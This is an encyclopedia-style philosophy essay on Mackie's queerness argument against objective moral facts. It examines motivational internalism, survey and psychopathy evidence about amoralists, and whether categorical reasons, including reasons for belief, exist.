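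In *Are all normative judgements desire-like?*, Jane judges that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present, and this judgement seems to have no power to move Jane to do anything. If she is right and Jeff knows it too, then they both know the same fact, but it need move only Jeff. A believer in motivating facts can consistently say that the fact moves only the person whose duty it is, but then the motive depends on how the knower is related to the fact as well as on the fact itself.

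A defender of motivating facts might reply that similar effects can have different causes. A man may reach out for a real dagger or for a hallucinated one, but he is responding to a dagger only in the first case. Likewise, Ann may be responding to her duty and Beth to an appearance of duty. The test can't refute this. But Ann has the same belief as Beth, and that belief was enough to get Beth out of the house, so the defender has to explain why it would not have been enough for Ann.

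A better answer is that the fact moves Ann by way of her belief. Let F stand for the moral fact, J for the judgement and M for the motive. The false-belief test suggests that, once we know what someone judges, learning whether the judgement is true tells us nothing more about her motive:

Pr(M | J and F) = Pr(M | J)

It doesn't follow that F has nothing to do with M. Morton and Sampson show why inferences of this form fail, with a case they use against Gilbert Harman's argument that moral facts explain nothing about our moral beliefs. Suppose that the American president launches a nuclear bomb at Moscow, the bomb hits, and Russia retaliates. Given that the bomb hit, the chance of retaliation is the same whether or not we know about the president, but the president's act is obviously part of the explanation. In the same way, Ann's duty may explain her judgement, which explains her journey.

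On this answer, moral facts motivate people in an ordinary way, through their beliefs. Rain also gets people to carry umbrellas through their beliefs about it, and no one thinks rain has a power over the will. The link from the moral fact to the belief might still be odd, particularly if moral facts are not part of the natural world and cannot cause anything, but that is a puzzle about moral knowledge. Townend thinks a realist can largely answer it by pointing to mathematics, which people seem to know by reasoning, without any special faculty for detecting numbers.

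The defender might instead object that Ann is a poor example. Plato's philosophers come to know the Good after years of training, while Ann has only remembered a promise. Perhaps only their kind of acquaintance with the Good guarantees a motive. Townend doubts that anyone could verify that a person had it, so cases like Ann's and Beth's cannot refute the claim. They can't support it either, because if the motives people ordinarily feel come from their judgements, those motives are no evidence that moral facts would have such power.

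Error theorists have to accept the main result of the test, since they think all beliefs about objective duties are false. In their view, everyone who has ever been moved by the thought of an objective duty was in Beth's position. Their first premise therefore has to be a claim about what would count as a moral fact, not a report of how moral facts have affected people. *Error theory and motivation* models such claims on phlogiston. An explorer could use the word competently while knowing little chemistry, because he would defer to the chemists, who firmly held certain claims about the substance. Nothing turned out to fit those claims, so there was no phlogiston. The error theorist thus needs the power to motivate to be as central to the idea of a moral fact as those claims were to the idea of phlogiston.

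### Brink's reply

The American philosopher David Brink denies that morality and motivation are necessarily connected. He distinguishes three versions of the claim: that moral facts themselves supply motives, that moral beliefs do, and that recognising a moral fact does. He rejects all three, arguing that an amoralist is possible.

Townend gives a separate argument that the facts do not supply motives directly. If they did, people's moral motives would agree far more than they do. In the dispute over whether abortion should be legal, people on both sides seem to act from moral conviction. Even if the facts pull everyone in the same direction, interference from other motives would explain only why some people's moral motives are weaker than others', not why they point in opposite directions.

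If Brink is right, the objection loses its first premise. The error theorist could then say instead that most people believe that moral requirements can move anyone, whatever that person wants. Even if most people do believe this, and the belief is false, it doesn't follow that there are no moral requirements. Most people once believed that whales were fish, and when they learned otherwise they did not conclude that there were no whales. The error theorist would have to show not just that the belief about motives is popular, but that it is more like the chemists' beliefs about phlogiston, whose falsity did mean that there was no phlogiston.

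Everyday expectations seem to give Brink more trouble, since they may look like evidence of a necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation, but he can explain them by appeal to common desires. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues observe in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* that if someone judges that eating meat is wrong, we expect her to avoid it and are likely to doubt her sincerity if she shows no sign of wanting to. Similarly, if a man tells us that the ice on a pond is too thin to walk on, we expect him to keep off it, and if he walks across we doubt that he meant what he said. That expectation comes from the nearly universal desire not to drown. Brink can say that we expect moral judgements to motivate because nearly everyone cares to some extent about doing right, or about the people whom wrongdoing hurts.

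Someone who stopped caring about his own life could still know everything about the ice. On Brink's view, someone who stopped caring about morality could likewise know everything about right and wrong. Many people find the claim about morality harder to believe, but that is a weak argument against it.

### Tännsjö's reply

Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks that a realist can admit a necessary connection and still reject Mackie's explanation of it. In *A realist and internalist response to one of Mackie's arguments from queerness*, Tännsjö (2015) explains that the connection comes from what we count as *accepting* a norm, not from a "magnetic force" in moral properties. If someone has no readiness at all to follow a norm, we say that she hasn't accepted it.

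Many necessary connections come from how we use words. Vegetarians necessarily don't eat meat because we don't call people who eat it vegetarians, not because some force stops them. Similarly, if Tännsjö is right, everyone who accepts a norm has some inclination to follow it because we don't say that people without that inclination accept it. Beth meets this condition as easily as Ann does, so the false-belief test doesn't threaten Tännsjö's view.

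The reply shows that a necessary connection between morality and motive need not involve a strange power in moral facts. It less clearly vindicates the motivation claim, which is about grasping a duty, because accepting a norm may involve more than that. A student might work through an excellent argument that she ought to give money to famine relief, find no fault in it and believe the conclusion, but feel no inclination to give. Tännsjö can say that she has not accepted the norm, but she still seems to know that she ought to give. If she does, moral knowledge can leave a person unmoved, and Tännsjö and Brink disagree more about how to describe her than about her actual state of mind.

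Tännsjö could avoid this by holding that she doesn't believe the conclusion, because believing it also requires some readiness to act. But then he needs to say what that readiness is. If it is a separate desire that must accompany the belief before we count the belief as moral, the motive comes from the desire, which is consistent with the Humean theory. If the belief supplies the readiness by itself, he has to argue against the Humean theory.

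### Beliefs that move people by themselves

Some philosophers dispute the Humean theory of motivation. Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, argues that the theory is not common sense, that Hume never established it and that no good argument supports it. Proctor holds that moral truths are truths about reasons for action, and that people who respond to those reasons as they should are thereby moved to act.

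Everyday explanations often leave desires out. A driver who brakes hard will explain that there was a child in the road, but he is unlikely to add that he wanted not to hit her. An anti-Humean accepts this explanation as complete and says that seeing the child was enough to make him brake. A Humean says that the desire was there all along and was too obvious to mention. Both can describe every such case in their own terms, which is why these examples have not settled the matter.

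If the anti-Humeans are right, the second premise of the objection is doubtful, because moral knowledge would not be the only knowledge that moves people without the help of a separate desire. The other examples should not themselves be moral ones. The driver may have braked because he thought it would be wrong to hit a child, which would be another case of moral motivation. A better example is a person who books a dentist's appointment because she believes that her tooth will otherwise hurt next month, if her belief really moves her without a separate desire.

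Still, an example like this shows only that a belief *can* motivate someone. *Are all normative judgements desire-like?* compares the power of a normative judgement to motivate with the power of water to quench thirst, which water has even when nobody is drinking it. Similarly, some people believe that their teeth will hurt next month and do nothing, perhaps without feeling any urge to pick up the phone. But anyone who knew Mackie's moral facts would have to be motivated by them. So the anti-Humean can explain how moral knowledge might motivate without a separate desire, but must still explain why it could never fail to.

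Proctor's account is also more modest than Mackie's picture because it treats moral reasons as contributing to the case for an act without always deciding it. So a philosopher can reject the Humean theory and tie moral knowledge to motivation without believing in anything like the overriding motive that Mackie attributed to the Form of the Good.

### Why Olson gives this version up

Jonas Olson, an error theorist, tried to rebuild Mackie's case in *Moral Error Theory* (2014). His main opponents are non-naturalists, realists who hold that moral facts are not facts the sciences study. Morton and Sampson report that he rejects a queerness argument about motivation because it depends on an implausibly strong version of motivational internalism, which few non-naturalists accept. His own case is about reasons that do not depend on desires or conventions.

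The objection depends on the strong version because weaker ones do not make moral facts look very strange. If moral knowledge only *normally* moves people, Brink can explain the regularity by their ordinary desires. Christine Korsgaard holds that moral considerations must be able to move people insofar as they are rational. Townend points out that, on this view, a person could remain unmoved but would then be irrational. Evidence is connected to belief in a similar way. A weather report gives a rational person grounds to expect rain, but a stubborn person may ignore it, and nobody thinks this makes weather reports metaphysically suspect.

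Olson's reason is that few non-naturalists accept the strong version and that it is implausible. The second part matters more, because if the strong version were part of the very idea of a moral fact, non-naturalists would be committed to it even if they rejected it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Error Theory*, even Olson's most charitable reconstruction of Mackie's argument relies on moral facts guaranteeing motivation, and it is far from clear that they would. Without that guarantee, the argument refutes a kind of moral fact that most of Olson's opponents never believed in.

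### What escaping the objection costs

A few philosophers did believe in facts that motivate, or in something close to them. The queerness objection is still a good one against Plato's Form of the Good, as Mackie describes it. Someone who believes in the Form has to explain how a fact outside anyone's mind could move everyone who grasped it and override all their other motives. Tännsjö's account of acceptance does not explain this, because it gives facts no such power. Examples of ordinary beliefs that sometimes move people do not explain it either.

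Realists can escape the objection by claiming less about moral facts, but the alternatives have drawbacks. In Brink's version of realism, the influence of moral knowledge depends on what people happen to care about, and Mackie would say, as he did in 1980, that this gives up prescriptivity. A realist who sides with the anti-Humeans can no longer explain all action simply by desires and beliefs about means, and must explain why a belief that motivates one person doesn't motivate another. Neither position affects the authority claim, so these realists may still say that everyone has reason to do what morality requires.

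Those who deny that moral knowledge guarantees a motive have to give up Plato's argument for philosopher-kings. On their view, a ruler could know exactly what justice requires and still govern unjustly, so citizens would also need to know what the ruler cared about.

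## Whether moral judgement reliably moves people

People who conclude that an act would be wrong usually stop considering it. Björklund and colleagues treat this as a familiar part of deliberation, and add that the conclusion that one ought to do something typically leads to a decision to do it. But "usually" and "typically" are weaker than the motivation claim, which rules out even one person who grasps a duty and remains unmoved. With J for a moral judgement and M for a motive that comes from it, the two ideas are:

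Necessary connection: □ (J → M)

Reliable connection: Pr(M | J) is high among human beings

One clear case of someone making a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it would refute the claim that the two are necessarily connected, but would hardly affect the claim that they are reliably connected. The case would refute the motivation claim itself only if the judgement also amounted to knowledge. Finding a motive in every person ever studied would show that the connection is very reliable, but not that it is necessary.

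Philosophers have not always distinguished claims about human psychology from claims about the concept of a moral judgement. Eggers points out that Hume seems to be describing psychology, whereas the modern philosophers who use his argument usually mean to say something about the concept. In his chapter of the collection *Motivational Internalism*, Jesse Prinz defends internalism as a thesis about how minds work, because he thinks that intuitions alone cannot settle the debate.

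### The amoralist and the inverted commas

Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) describe an amoralist in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*. A shopper is choosing between two identical phones at the same price when the cashier tells her that taking the left one will send $20 to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it would be a typical case of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she feels no impulse to take it and says she doesn't care which phone she gets. Since she would give up nothing by taking the left phone, no stronger desire can have outweighed a weak moral one.

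Externalists see nothing contradictory in this story. Internalists usually reply that the shopper uses moral words without making moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested in 1952 that such people use "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean "what other people call wrong". Michael Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words correctly using a device. It is at least debatable whether this person judges that a tomato is red or only that sighted people would call it red.

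The reply is weak if the only evidence that someone is using a moral word in inverted commas is that they lack the motive. An internalist who treats every missing motive as proof of a missing judgement rules out counterexamples, but only by making the view uninformative. Internalists need some other way to tell a moral opinion from an imitation of one.

Disagreement with the majority would be one sign that a person who isn't moved by her moral judgement still means it. Suppose a shopper thinks that eating meat is wrong, although everyone she knows thinks it harmless, and defends her view with arguments she worked out herself. Then she orders a steak without reluctance. She can't be reporting what the people around her call wrong. An internalist might say that she is reporting what follows from principles other people accept, but working that out for herself is most of what we ordinarily mean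 by having a moral opinion.

### What ordinary speakers say

Surveys can show whether non-philosophers share philosophers' intuitions about amoralists, and whether people who credit an amoralist with moral beliefs mean only inverted-commas beliefs. They cannot show whether amoralists exist.

In 2002 Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who had hurt and killed people for their money and said he knew it was wrong but didn't care. 85% answered that John really understood that hurting others is wrong. Björnsson and colleagues repeated the survey word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% agreed. The researchers also doubted the design, because John might still have had some slight wish to avoid wrongdoing, and because readers who want to hold a murderer responsible may be too ready to say he understood what he was doing.

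Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013), used a less dramatic case. A woman watches a television programme about a famine and is not at all motivated to give money. They asked 176 people, almost all students, whether it *could* be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give, and 76% said yes. When the description added that she was mentally healthy, 79% said yes, and the figure was the same when it said instead that she was deeply depressed. These results fit poorly with the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates people who are functioning normally. Philosophers who hold that view would expect "no" about the healthy woman and "yes" about the depressed one.

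The case in which the woman was a psychopath was the only one where most respondents (58%) said no. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that these respondents thought someone incapable of empathy cannot make moral judgements at all, which would make her lack of motivation irrelevant.

Björnsson and colleagues object to the word "could" because some respondents may have thought the question was about what was likely. But that misreading would explain a mistaken "no" better than a mistaken "yes", so it gives little reason to discount the majority who answered "yes". In their own surveys, Björnsson and colleagues asked whether the phone shopper *actually* understood, or believed, that her choice was wrong, and varied the reason her judgement did not determine what she did.

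| Why the judgement did not decide her choice | Said she understands | Said she believes |
|---|---|---|
| She felt torn, but preferred the colour of the other phone | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis had left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| She lacked compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| No reason given | 55% | 36% |

Some of these groups had only about 40 members, and not all the differences between neighbouring rows are statistically significant. Still, the pattern suggests that people expect a moral judgement to motivate the person who makes it, except when they can see what prevented it. That fits a defeasible connection better than a strict one. It also conflicts with the earlier survey, in which most respondents saw no difficulty in a healthy woman being unmoved by her moral judgement, so the wording of the question seems to matter a great deal.

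To test the inverted-commas reply, Björnsson and colleagues told another group that the shopper called acts "morally wrong" only because most people in her society did. In this group, 45% still said that she believed her choice was wrong, almost the same as the 46% for the shopper without empathy. They conclude that if people use "believes" this loosely, their willingness to say that an amoralist has moral beliefs is poor evidence for externalism.

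But respondents were also asked whether the shopper *herself thinks* that her choice is wrong. 49% said yes about the shopper without empathy, and only 20% about the one who copied other people. So respondents could tell a moral opinion from a copy, and nearly half of them still attributed an opinion to a woman who was completely unmoved. In a smaller Swedish sample, 32% did. The inverted-commas reply therefore doesn't account for most of the "yes" answers to that question. A nearly even split doesn't establish externalism, though. Metaethicists are also divided. In a PhilPapers survey of 102 of them, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 towards externalism.

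### Smith's argument from changes of mind

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tries to show that only internalists can properly explain the reliable connection between moral judgement and motivation. His argument does not depend on anyone's intuitions about amoralists.

Suppose a woman has always voted for a libertarian party because she thought it was right. Shortly before an election, a friend convinces her that her basic values were mistaken and that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for them. Smith thinks good people's motives reliably follow their judgements in this way, and asks why.

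An internalist can say that this is just what moral judgement does in a rational person. An externalist has to explain it by a desire that the woman already had, which her new judgement redirects. It can't be her old wish for lower taxes, since that still favours the libertarians. The remaining candidate is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call a desire *de dicto*. Lerner (2018), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation*, contrasts it with a desire *de re*, where someone wants to do what is in fact right but thinks of it in other terms, for example as saving a drowning child.

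Smith objects that good people care directly about their children, about honesty and about whether others are suffering. Someone who cared about these things only because it was right to do so would have what he calls a moral "fetish".

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied in 1999 that a desire to be moral need not push direct concerns aside, and can help to produce them. A man may start visiting an elderly neighbour because he thinks he ought to, and a month later visit because he enjoys her company and worries about her. His first motive explains why his behaviour changed when his judgement did. His second is the kind of direct concern Smith wants. Lerner mentions a related proposal by Jamie Dreier, in which the standing desire is a second-order desire to have the right direct concerns, whatever they are.

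Other philosophers deny that anything is wrong with the *de dicto* desire. Lerner imagines Delilah, who owns a factory farm and knows everything about how it runs and how it affects the environment and the economy. She has never settled whether it is wrong to run a factory farm, and now sits down to think it through. If all she wanted was, say, to spare animals pain or to keep her customers happy, she would already know what to do. She must therefore want to do what is right under that description. Lerner thinks this desire is rational and does her credit.

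I find this persuasive as an answer to the charge of fetishism. Delilah is much like the voter in the middle of the argument with her friend, when she doesn't yet know which party she ought to support and wants to find out. If a desire to do what is right is respectable while she is making up her mind, it is hard to see why it becomes a vice afterwards. Lerner does not intend the case to support externalism, however. He argues that the standard theories of morality, including the realist ones, cannot easily explain why such a desire is rational.

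Smith's argument is about good people, so it would not exclude amoralists on its own. An externalist can agree that moral judgements reliably move anyone who is good. Smith wants to establish that they necessarily move anyone who is practically *rational*, and for that he must also show that a clear-headed person who lacks the good person's motives is irrational.

### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse. If psychopaths make ordinary moral judgements but feel no inclination to act on them, then amoralists exist.

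Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (2010), compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. The men read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would do some good. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to send a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In the other 14, it involved physical contact, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. All three groups approved of the impersonal harms more often, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. They also did not differ on a questionnaire about the importance of keeping promises and not stealing. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths.

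These results give direct but limited support to only the first half of the title. With 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In eight of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths approved of it more often than the comparison groups did, though not significantly. Participants also answered "Would you do it?", which is about what they would choose rather than what is right. The wording may matter, because *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites studies in which psychopathy was associated with choosing to sacrifice one person for several but not with judging that this was right.

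The study did not measure moral motivation, and a flat response to a stressful task is not the same as indifference to wrongdoing. The psychopaths' crimes do not prove indifference either, since people often do things they feel some reluctance to do. Nobody presents the other offenders as amoralists, yet 35% of them had committed murder, compared with 29% of the psychopaths.

Earlier research had seemed to show that psychopaths lack moral understanding. Most people think that hitting a waiter is a different sort of offence from wearing pyjamas to the restaurant, but adult psychopaths tended to rate both as equally forbidden. The prisoners in these studies may have condemned everything to look good. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to prevent this by giving 109 imprisoned offenders a forced-choice version of the task.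 Total psychopathy score did not predict how well the offenders did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) replies that the new version made the task too easy by telling the offenders that exactly half of the items belonged in each category. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their answers, and Levy points out that an intelligent person can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words. This is the inverted-commas reply applied to an experiment. A test with agreed right answers can't distinguish someone who thinks that hitting waiters is wrong from someone who only knows that it is generally thought wrong. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist also did worse.

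Larger datasets suggest that psychopathy has a small overall effect on moral judgement. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) cite an earlier meta-analysis of 23 studies, in which psychopathy had a correlation of 0.10 with measures of moral reasoning and 0.16 with answers to sacrificial dilemmas. These correlations account for only about 1 and 3 per cent of the variation. Among their own 191 undergraduates, higher scores on a scale for selfish and manipulative attitudes were associated with less principled moral reasoning (a correlation of −0.29), but coldheartedness, the trait one would expect to matter most, had no significant relation to any of the moral measures.

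These averages may hide deficits that the usual tests miss. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that people with strong psychopathic traits judge differently when asked about causing someone emotional distress, which the standard dilemmas were not designed to isolate. Another study, described in the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathy changed only people's grasp of what society thinks, it should be related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggest that psychopathy is linked to differences in both people's grasp of social standards and their personal standards. To the extent that psychopaths' personal standards differ, they are not amoralists, because an amoralist shares other people's moral judgements and lacks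 only the motive to act on them.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that the counterexample comes from a different group of patients, those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Such damage can make a previously responsible adult reckless and inconsiderate while leaving intelligence and knowledge largely intact. Roskies relied on other researchers' published clinical work. The patients gave ordinary answers to moral questions but lacked the slight increase in sweating that emotionally charged pictures normally produce. She took their answers to show that they still make moral judgements, and the missing sweat response, together with their conduct, to show that these judgements no longer motivate them.

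Michael Cholbi questioned whether such patients have the moral beliefs their answers suggest. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected that the questions were mostly about hypothetical cases, whereas internalism concerns what a person thinks she herself ought to do here and now. They also doubted that sweating is a good measure of motivation. Roskies defended her reading in later papers, but the lack of a bodily response to pictures is weak evidence that someone has no motive to keep her promises.

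Later work also qualified the claim that the patients' judgements are normal. Cima and colleagues report that the patients answer most dilemmas as other people do, but are more willing to endorse harming someone face to face when this would greatly benefit others. The difference is narrow, but it makes the patients a less clear example of people whose moral judgement is unchanged but who have lost the motive to act on it.

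### From human beings to other minds

Strandberg and Björklund cite an argument by Cholbi that depression typically leaves people's moral motivation in place, even though it can drain their interest in almost everything. This suggests that depressed people are not typically amoralists, and that the connection between moral judgement and motivation in human beings is stronger than many philosophers assume. Research on psychopathy and brain damage has not shown that moral motivation ever disappears completely while judgement stays intact.

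The evidence doesn't settle whether moral judgements motivate by themselves or, as Brink holds, with the help of common desires. On either view, they should move nearly everyone. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need people who make moral judgements but lack those desires. Psychopaths are the obvious candidates, but internalists dispute whether they make moral judgements.

More surveys would not do much to settle this question. If every respondent refused to say that the phone shopper believed her choice was wrong, we would have learned how people use the word "believes". A creature could still classify acts as right or wrong as accurately as we do and feel no inclination to act accordingly, whatever we called its state of mind.

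Only Smith's version of internalism could apply beyond human beings, because it is about rational agents of any kind. But human evidence supports it only through his explanation of why good people's motives follow their moral judgements, and a desire to do what is right would also explain this. The evidence does not suggest that a rational agent must have that desire. Smith needs an argument about what rationality requires to show either that a rational agent must have the desire or that its moral judgements would move it without one.

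## The queerness objection to reasons that bind everyone

A realist can admit that some people know their duty and feel nothing about it, and still hold that those people have a reason to do it. An error theorist can then aim the queerness objection at that reason:

1. If there were objective moral facts, they would give people reasons to act whatever those people wanted, whatever their roles and whatever the conventions of their society.
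2. Reasons of this kind would be utterly unlike anything else known to us.
3. We can explain why people believe in such reasons without supposing that there are any.
4. So we should not believe in objective moral facts.

None of these steps mentions motives. Carol, the cousin who forgot her promise to visit her aunt in hospital, has no motive to go, but a realist will say she has a reason to. A realist could answer the motivational objection by saying that moral beliefs, rather than moral facts, motivate people, but that answer doesn't work here because Carol's reason can't come from a belief she doesn't have.

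### What is strange about such reasons

Richard Garner argued in 1990 that moral facts would be "unusual in an unusual way", because they would demand things of people. We know what it is for a friend or a job to make demands on us. When a friend demands an apology, someone wants it. An objective moral demand would come from nobody, and Garner found it "hard to make sense of a demand without a demander". Anandi Hattiangadi's contrast with mathematics supports him. Even if numbers exist outside the natural world, the fact that 17 is prime does not require anyone to do anything. So a philosopher who accepts that such numbers exist could still find moral facts strange.

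A realist might reply that "demand" is only a metaphor, and that she believes only in reasons. Joyce's version of the objection doesn't use that metaphor. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he starts from the claims that moral obligations hold whether or not they serve a person's desires or interests, and that anyone under a moral obligation has a reason to comply. If there are moral obligations, then, some reasons do not depend on desires or interests. Joyce thinks that such reasons make no sense, and concludes that nobody has any moral obligations. The claim that they make no sense is stronger than Garner's claim that something is strange, because strange things may still exist. It also needs more support, which Joyce looks for in a version of reasons internalism.

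Olson locates the strangeness more precisely. A stranger's need for help is an ordinary fact. Olson finds it strange that the need should *favour* helping, if this favouring does not consist in anything about desires, rules or roles. He calls such a relation irreducibly normative. He argues that moral facts entail such relations, that the relations are queer, and that moral facts are therefore queer too.

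### Harmless reasons in chess and grammar

Olson accepts many of the reasons people talk about, including hypothetical reasons and reasons that consist in facts about rules. Morton and Sampson illustrate the second kind with chess and English grammar. A chess player has a reason not to move her rook diagonally, and a writer has a reason not to split an infinitive. Because these reasons consist in facts about the rules, the player loses hers if the rules change or if she stops caring about the game.

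A soldier's reason to obey a general doesn't depend on what the soldier wants, but Olson still counts it as harmless because obeying superiors is part of a soldier's role. The reasons he objects to would have to apply regardless of the agent's desires, the agent's role and the rules of any practice. For example, a moral reason not to torture would hold even for an interrogator whose job required torture, in a society that approved of it.

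When Olson grants that the chess player has a reason, he grants only that the rules of chess have "merely formal" normativity.

Zhou and Borchert (2023), in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, doubt that desire-based reasons are as harmless as Olson thinks. They describe a student who wants to pass tomorrow's logic exam but would also like to watch television tonight. Her wish to pass gives her a reason to read the logic book, however much she wants to watch television. Suppose this reason is just the fact that reading would probably help her get what she wants. If she watches television anyway, then either she didn't want to pass, or she wanted something else more, or she failed to see that reading would help. Zhou and Borchert argue that none of these is a failure of practical rationality, so it would make no sense to criticise her for ignoring a reason. They conclude that desire-based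 reasons also need an irreducible favouring relation.

Their list seems to leave out the possibility that the student wants above all to pass and knows that she needs to read, but stays on the sofa out of inertia. Olson could call this irrational by the standards people ordinarily apply to one another, without supposing that those standards have any deeper authority. But if Zhou and Borchert are right, an error theorist can't dismiss moral reasons as strange while treating the reason to take an umbrella as unproblematic.

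### Taxes and table manners

Finlay thinks ordinary moral claims concern only metaphysically unproblematic reasons. If he is right, the objection fails at its first step. He holds that every claim about reasons is relative to some end, and that people leave the end unstated when they moralise because this puts more pressure on the listener.

Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won’t Save the Moral Error Theorist*, sets out Olson's reply using two claims, that eating peas with a spoon is bad manners and that cheating on a tax declaration is morally wrong. Olson says that if both claims were relative to ends, someone who didn't share the ends could dismiss the claim about tax as easily as the claim about peas, and we don't think he can. Finlay answers that we care much more about moral ends than about polite eating. He adds that people seldom meet anyone who shares none of their values,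 so they may assume common ground when they argue about morality.

Olson thinks fundamental disagreement is more common than this, and cites disputes between socialists and neo-liberals. But both sides generally agree that poverty is bad, and their willingness to argue doesn't show that either believes in reasons that would bind someone who shared none of its concerns. Rowland (2020) gives a better example in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*. If a passer-by could save a drowning child by jumping into a pond, he seems to have a very strong reason to jump, even if he does not want to and his society does not require it.

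### From strange to non-existent

Realists may accept that moral facts involve such reasons and find nothing strange about them. Olson asks how such relations could exist, but he concedes, in a passage Rowland quotes, that the disagreement is at "a bedrock metaphysical level", where neither side can easily convince the other. So his case relies heavily on a rival explanation of moral belief.

The explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection favoured people who kept agreements, returned favours, looked after close relatives and punished those who broke important norms. Moral talk helped to enforce this behaviour, and on Olson's account it did so partly because people took moral reasons to be irreducible. If they had thought of morality as a kind of game, anyone could have escaped its rules by giving up the game. This claim about the role of irreducible reasons is less secure than the rest,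 since sympathy and fear of punishment might have made people follow the norms whatever they believed about the nature of reasons.

If the story explains moral belief completely, Olson can apply Occam's razor, which tells us to prefer theories that posit less. Morton and Sampson ask why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true. An error theorist cannot say, as Descartes and Leibniz did, that God made the laws of nature simple, because God is by definition morally perfect and his perfection would be a moral fact. Nor can Olson say that we have an irreducible reason to prefer simple theories. He suggests instead that simple theories tend to be true, so anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer them that error theory can accept.

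Morton and Sampson reply that there are two ways for a theory to be simpler. It may say nothing about the extra things, or it may deny that they exist. Let A stand for everything that the error theorist and the realist agree on, and B for the existence of moral facts:

Pr(A) ≥ Pr(A and B), always

Pr(A and not-B) > Pr(A and B), only in some cases

The first line shows that saying less is never riskier than saying more. But error theorists also deny B, and the form of their theory doesn't make not-B more probable than B. Morton and Sampson conclude that error theorists need evidence that would be more probable if there were no moral facts than if there were some. The evolutionary story does not seem to qualify, since believing in moral duties would have been just as useful in a world that contained them.

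An invented example shows what evidence would qualify. Suppose that evolution had a 60% chance of giving people their moral beliefs, whether or not there are moral facts, and that if there are moral facts, insight into them had an independent 50% chance of producing the same beliefs. Learning that evolution produced the beliefs would not be evidence for or against moral facts, because the chance was 60% either way. To that extent Morton and Sampson are right. But learning that evolution produced the beliefs *and insight did not* would favour the error theory, because the chance of that was 60% if there are no moral facts and only 30% if there are. So the error theorist has to show that moral insight played no part, not just that evolution could have produced the beliefs without it. A realist who thinks that moral facts have no influence on belief would escape this result, but she would then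 have to explain how anyone knows about them.

Morton and Sampson also discuss an objection about "Sneaky Witches", who never perform magic when there is any chance of leaving evidence. We surely shouldn't believe in such witches, and it may look as if only parsimony can rule them out. Morton and Sampson answer that if the evidence were neutral, we should suspend judgment about whether the witches exist. But they think the evidence is not neutral, because if there were magic, we would expect some people to be using it to get rich or cure diseases.

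The advice about neutral evidence helps realists less than it appears to. If nothing we observe favours either side about moral facts, following that advice would mean withholding belief in them, which realists do not do. They therefore need some positive ground for believing in reasons that bind everyone, and many of them look for it outside morality.

### Reasons for belief

A passenger reads on the departure board that her train leaves at 8.25. This is a reason for her to believe that it leaves at 8.25, whether or not she wants to believe it. Similarly, the evidence for evolution seems to be a reason to accept it even for someone who says that he doesn't care about evidence. Terence Cuneo and other realists use such cases to give moral reasons what Mackie called "companions in guilt". In Zhou and Borchert's version, the argument is short:

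1. Reasons for belief are categorical.
2. There are reasons for belief.
3. So there are categorical reasons.

This removes one ground for denying that there are *moral* reasons, though it doesn't prove that there are any. It also puts error theorists in an awkward position, because they offer their arguments as reasons to believe their conclusion.

In his 2014 book, Olson accepted the awkward consequence that there are no categorical reasons for belief, and tried to make it less alarming. He thought there could still be evidence, because smoke can reliably indicate fire whether or not anyone has a reason to believe there is a fire. People who want true beliefs would still have unproblematic reasons to follow the evidence, and so would people engaged in reasoning, much as chess players have reasons to follow the rules.

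Zhou and Borchert object that a reliable connection with the truth is not enough to provide a reason. They imagine friends at a party who ask a Ouija board for lottery numbers after it has gotten many ordinary questions wrong. Unknown to them, the board has a magical connection to the right numbers. A guest who trusted it would have a true belief from a source that was reliable about lotteries, but Zhou and Borchert think she would plainly be irrational. They acknowledge that philosophers who explain justification by reliability may dispute this.

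By 2018 Olson had a different answer. He suggested that belief, like the heart, has a function, which is to help people find their way around the world by carrying largely correct information. A reason for belief is then a consideration that makes a belief work as it should when someone bases the belief on it. This account involves nothing irreducible, because whether anyone has a reason to want well-functioning beliefs is a further question.

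Murphy's reply turns Olson's own argument about taxes and table manners against him. A man cannot dismiss the claim that it is irrational to believe that Tony Blair is an alien by saying that he has no interest in well-functioning beliefs, just as he cannot dismiss the wrongness of tax fraud by saying that he has no interest in morality. If this sort of authority shows that moral claims involve irreducible reasons, it shows the same about claims of irrationality. Murphy does not infer that the error theory is false. An error theorist with other evidence about what moral claims mean could still treat reasons for belief as functional.

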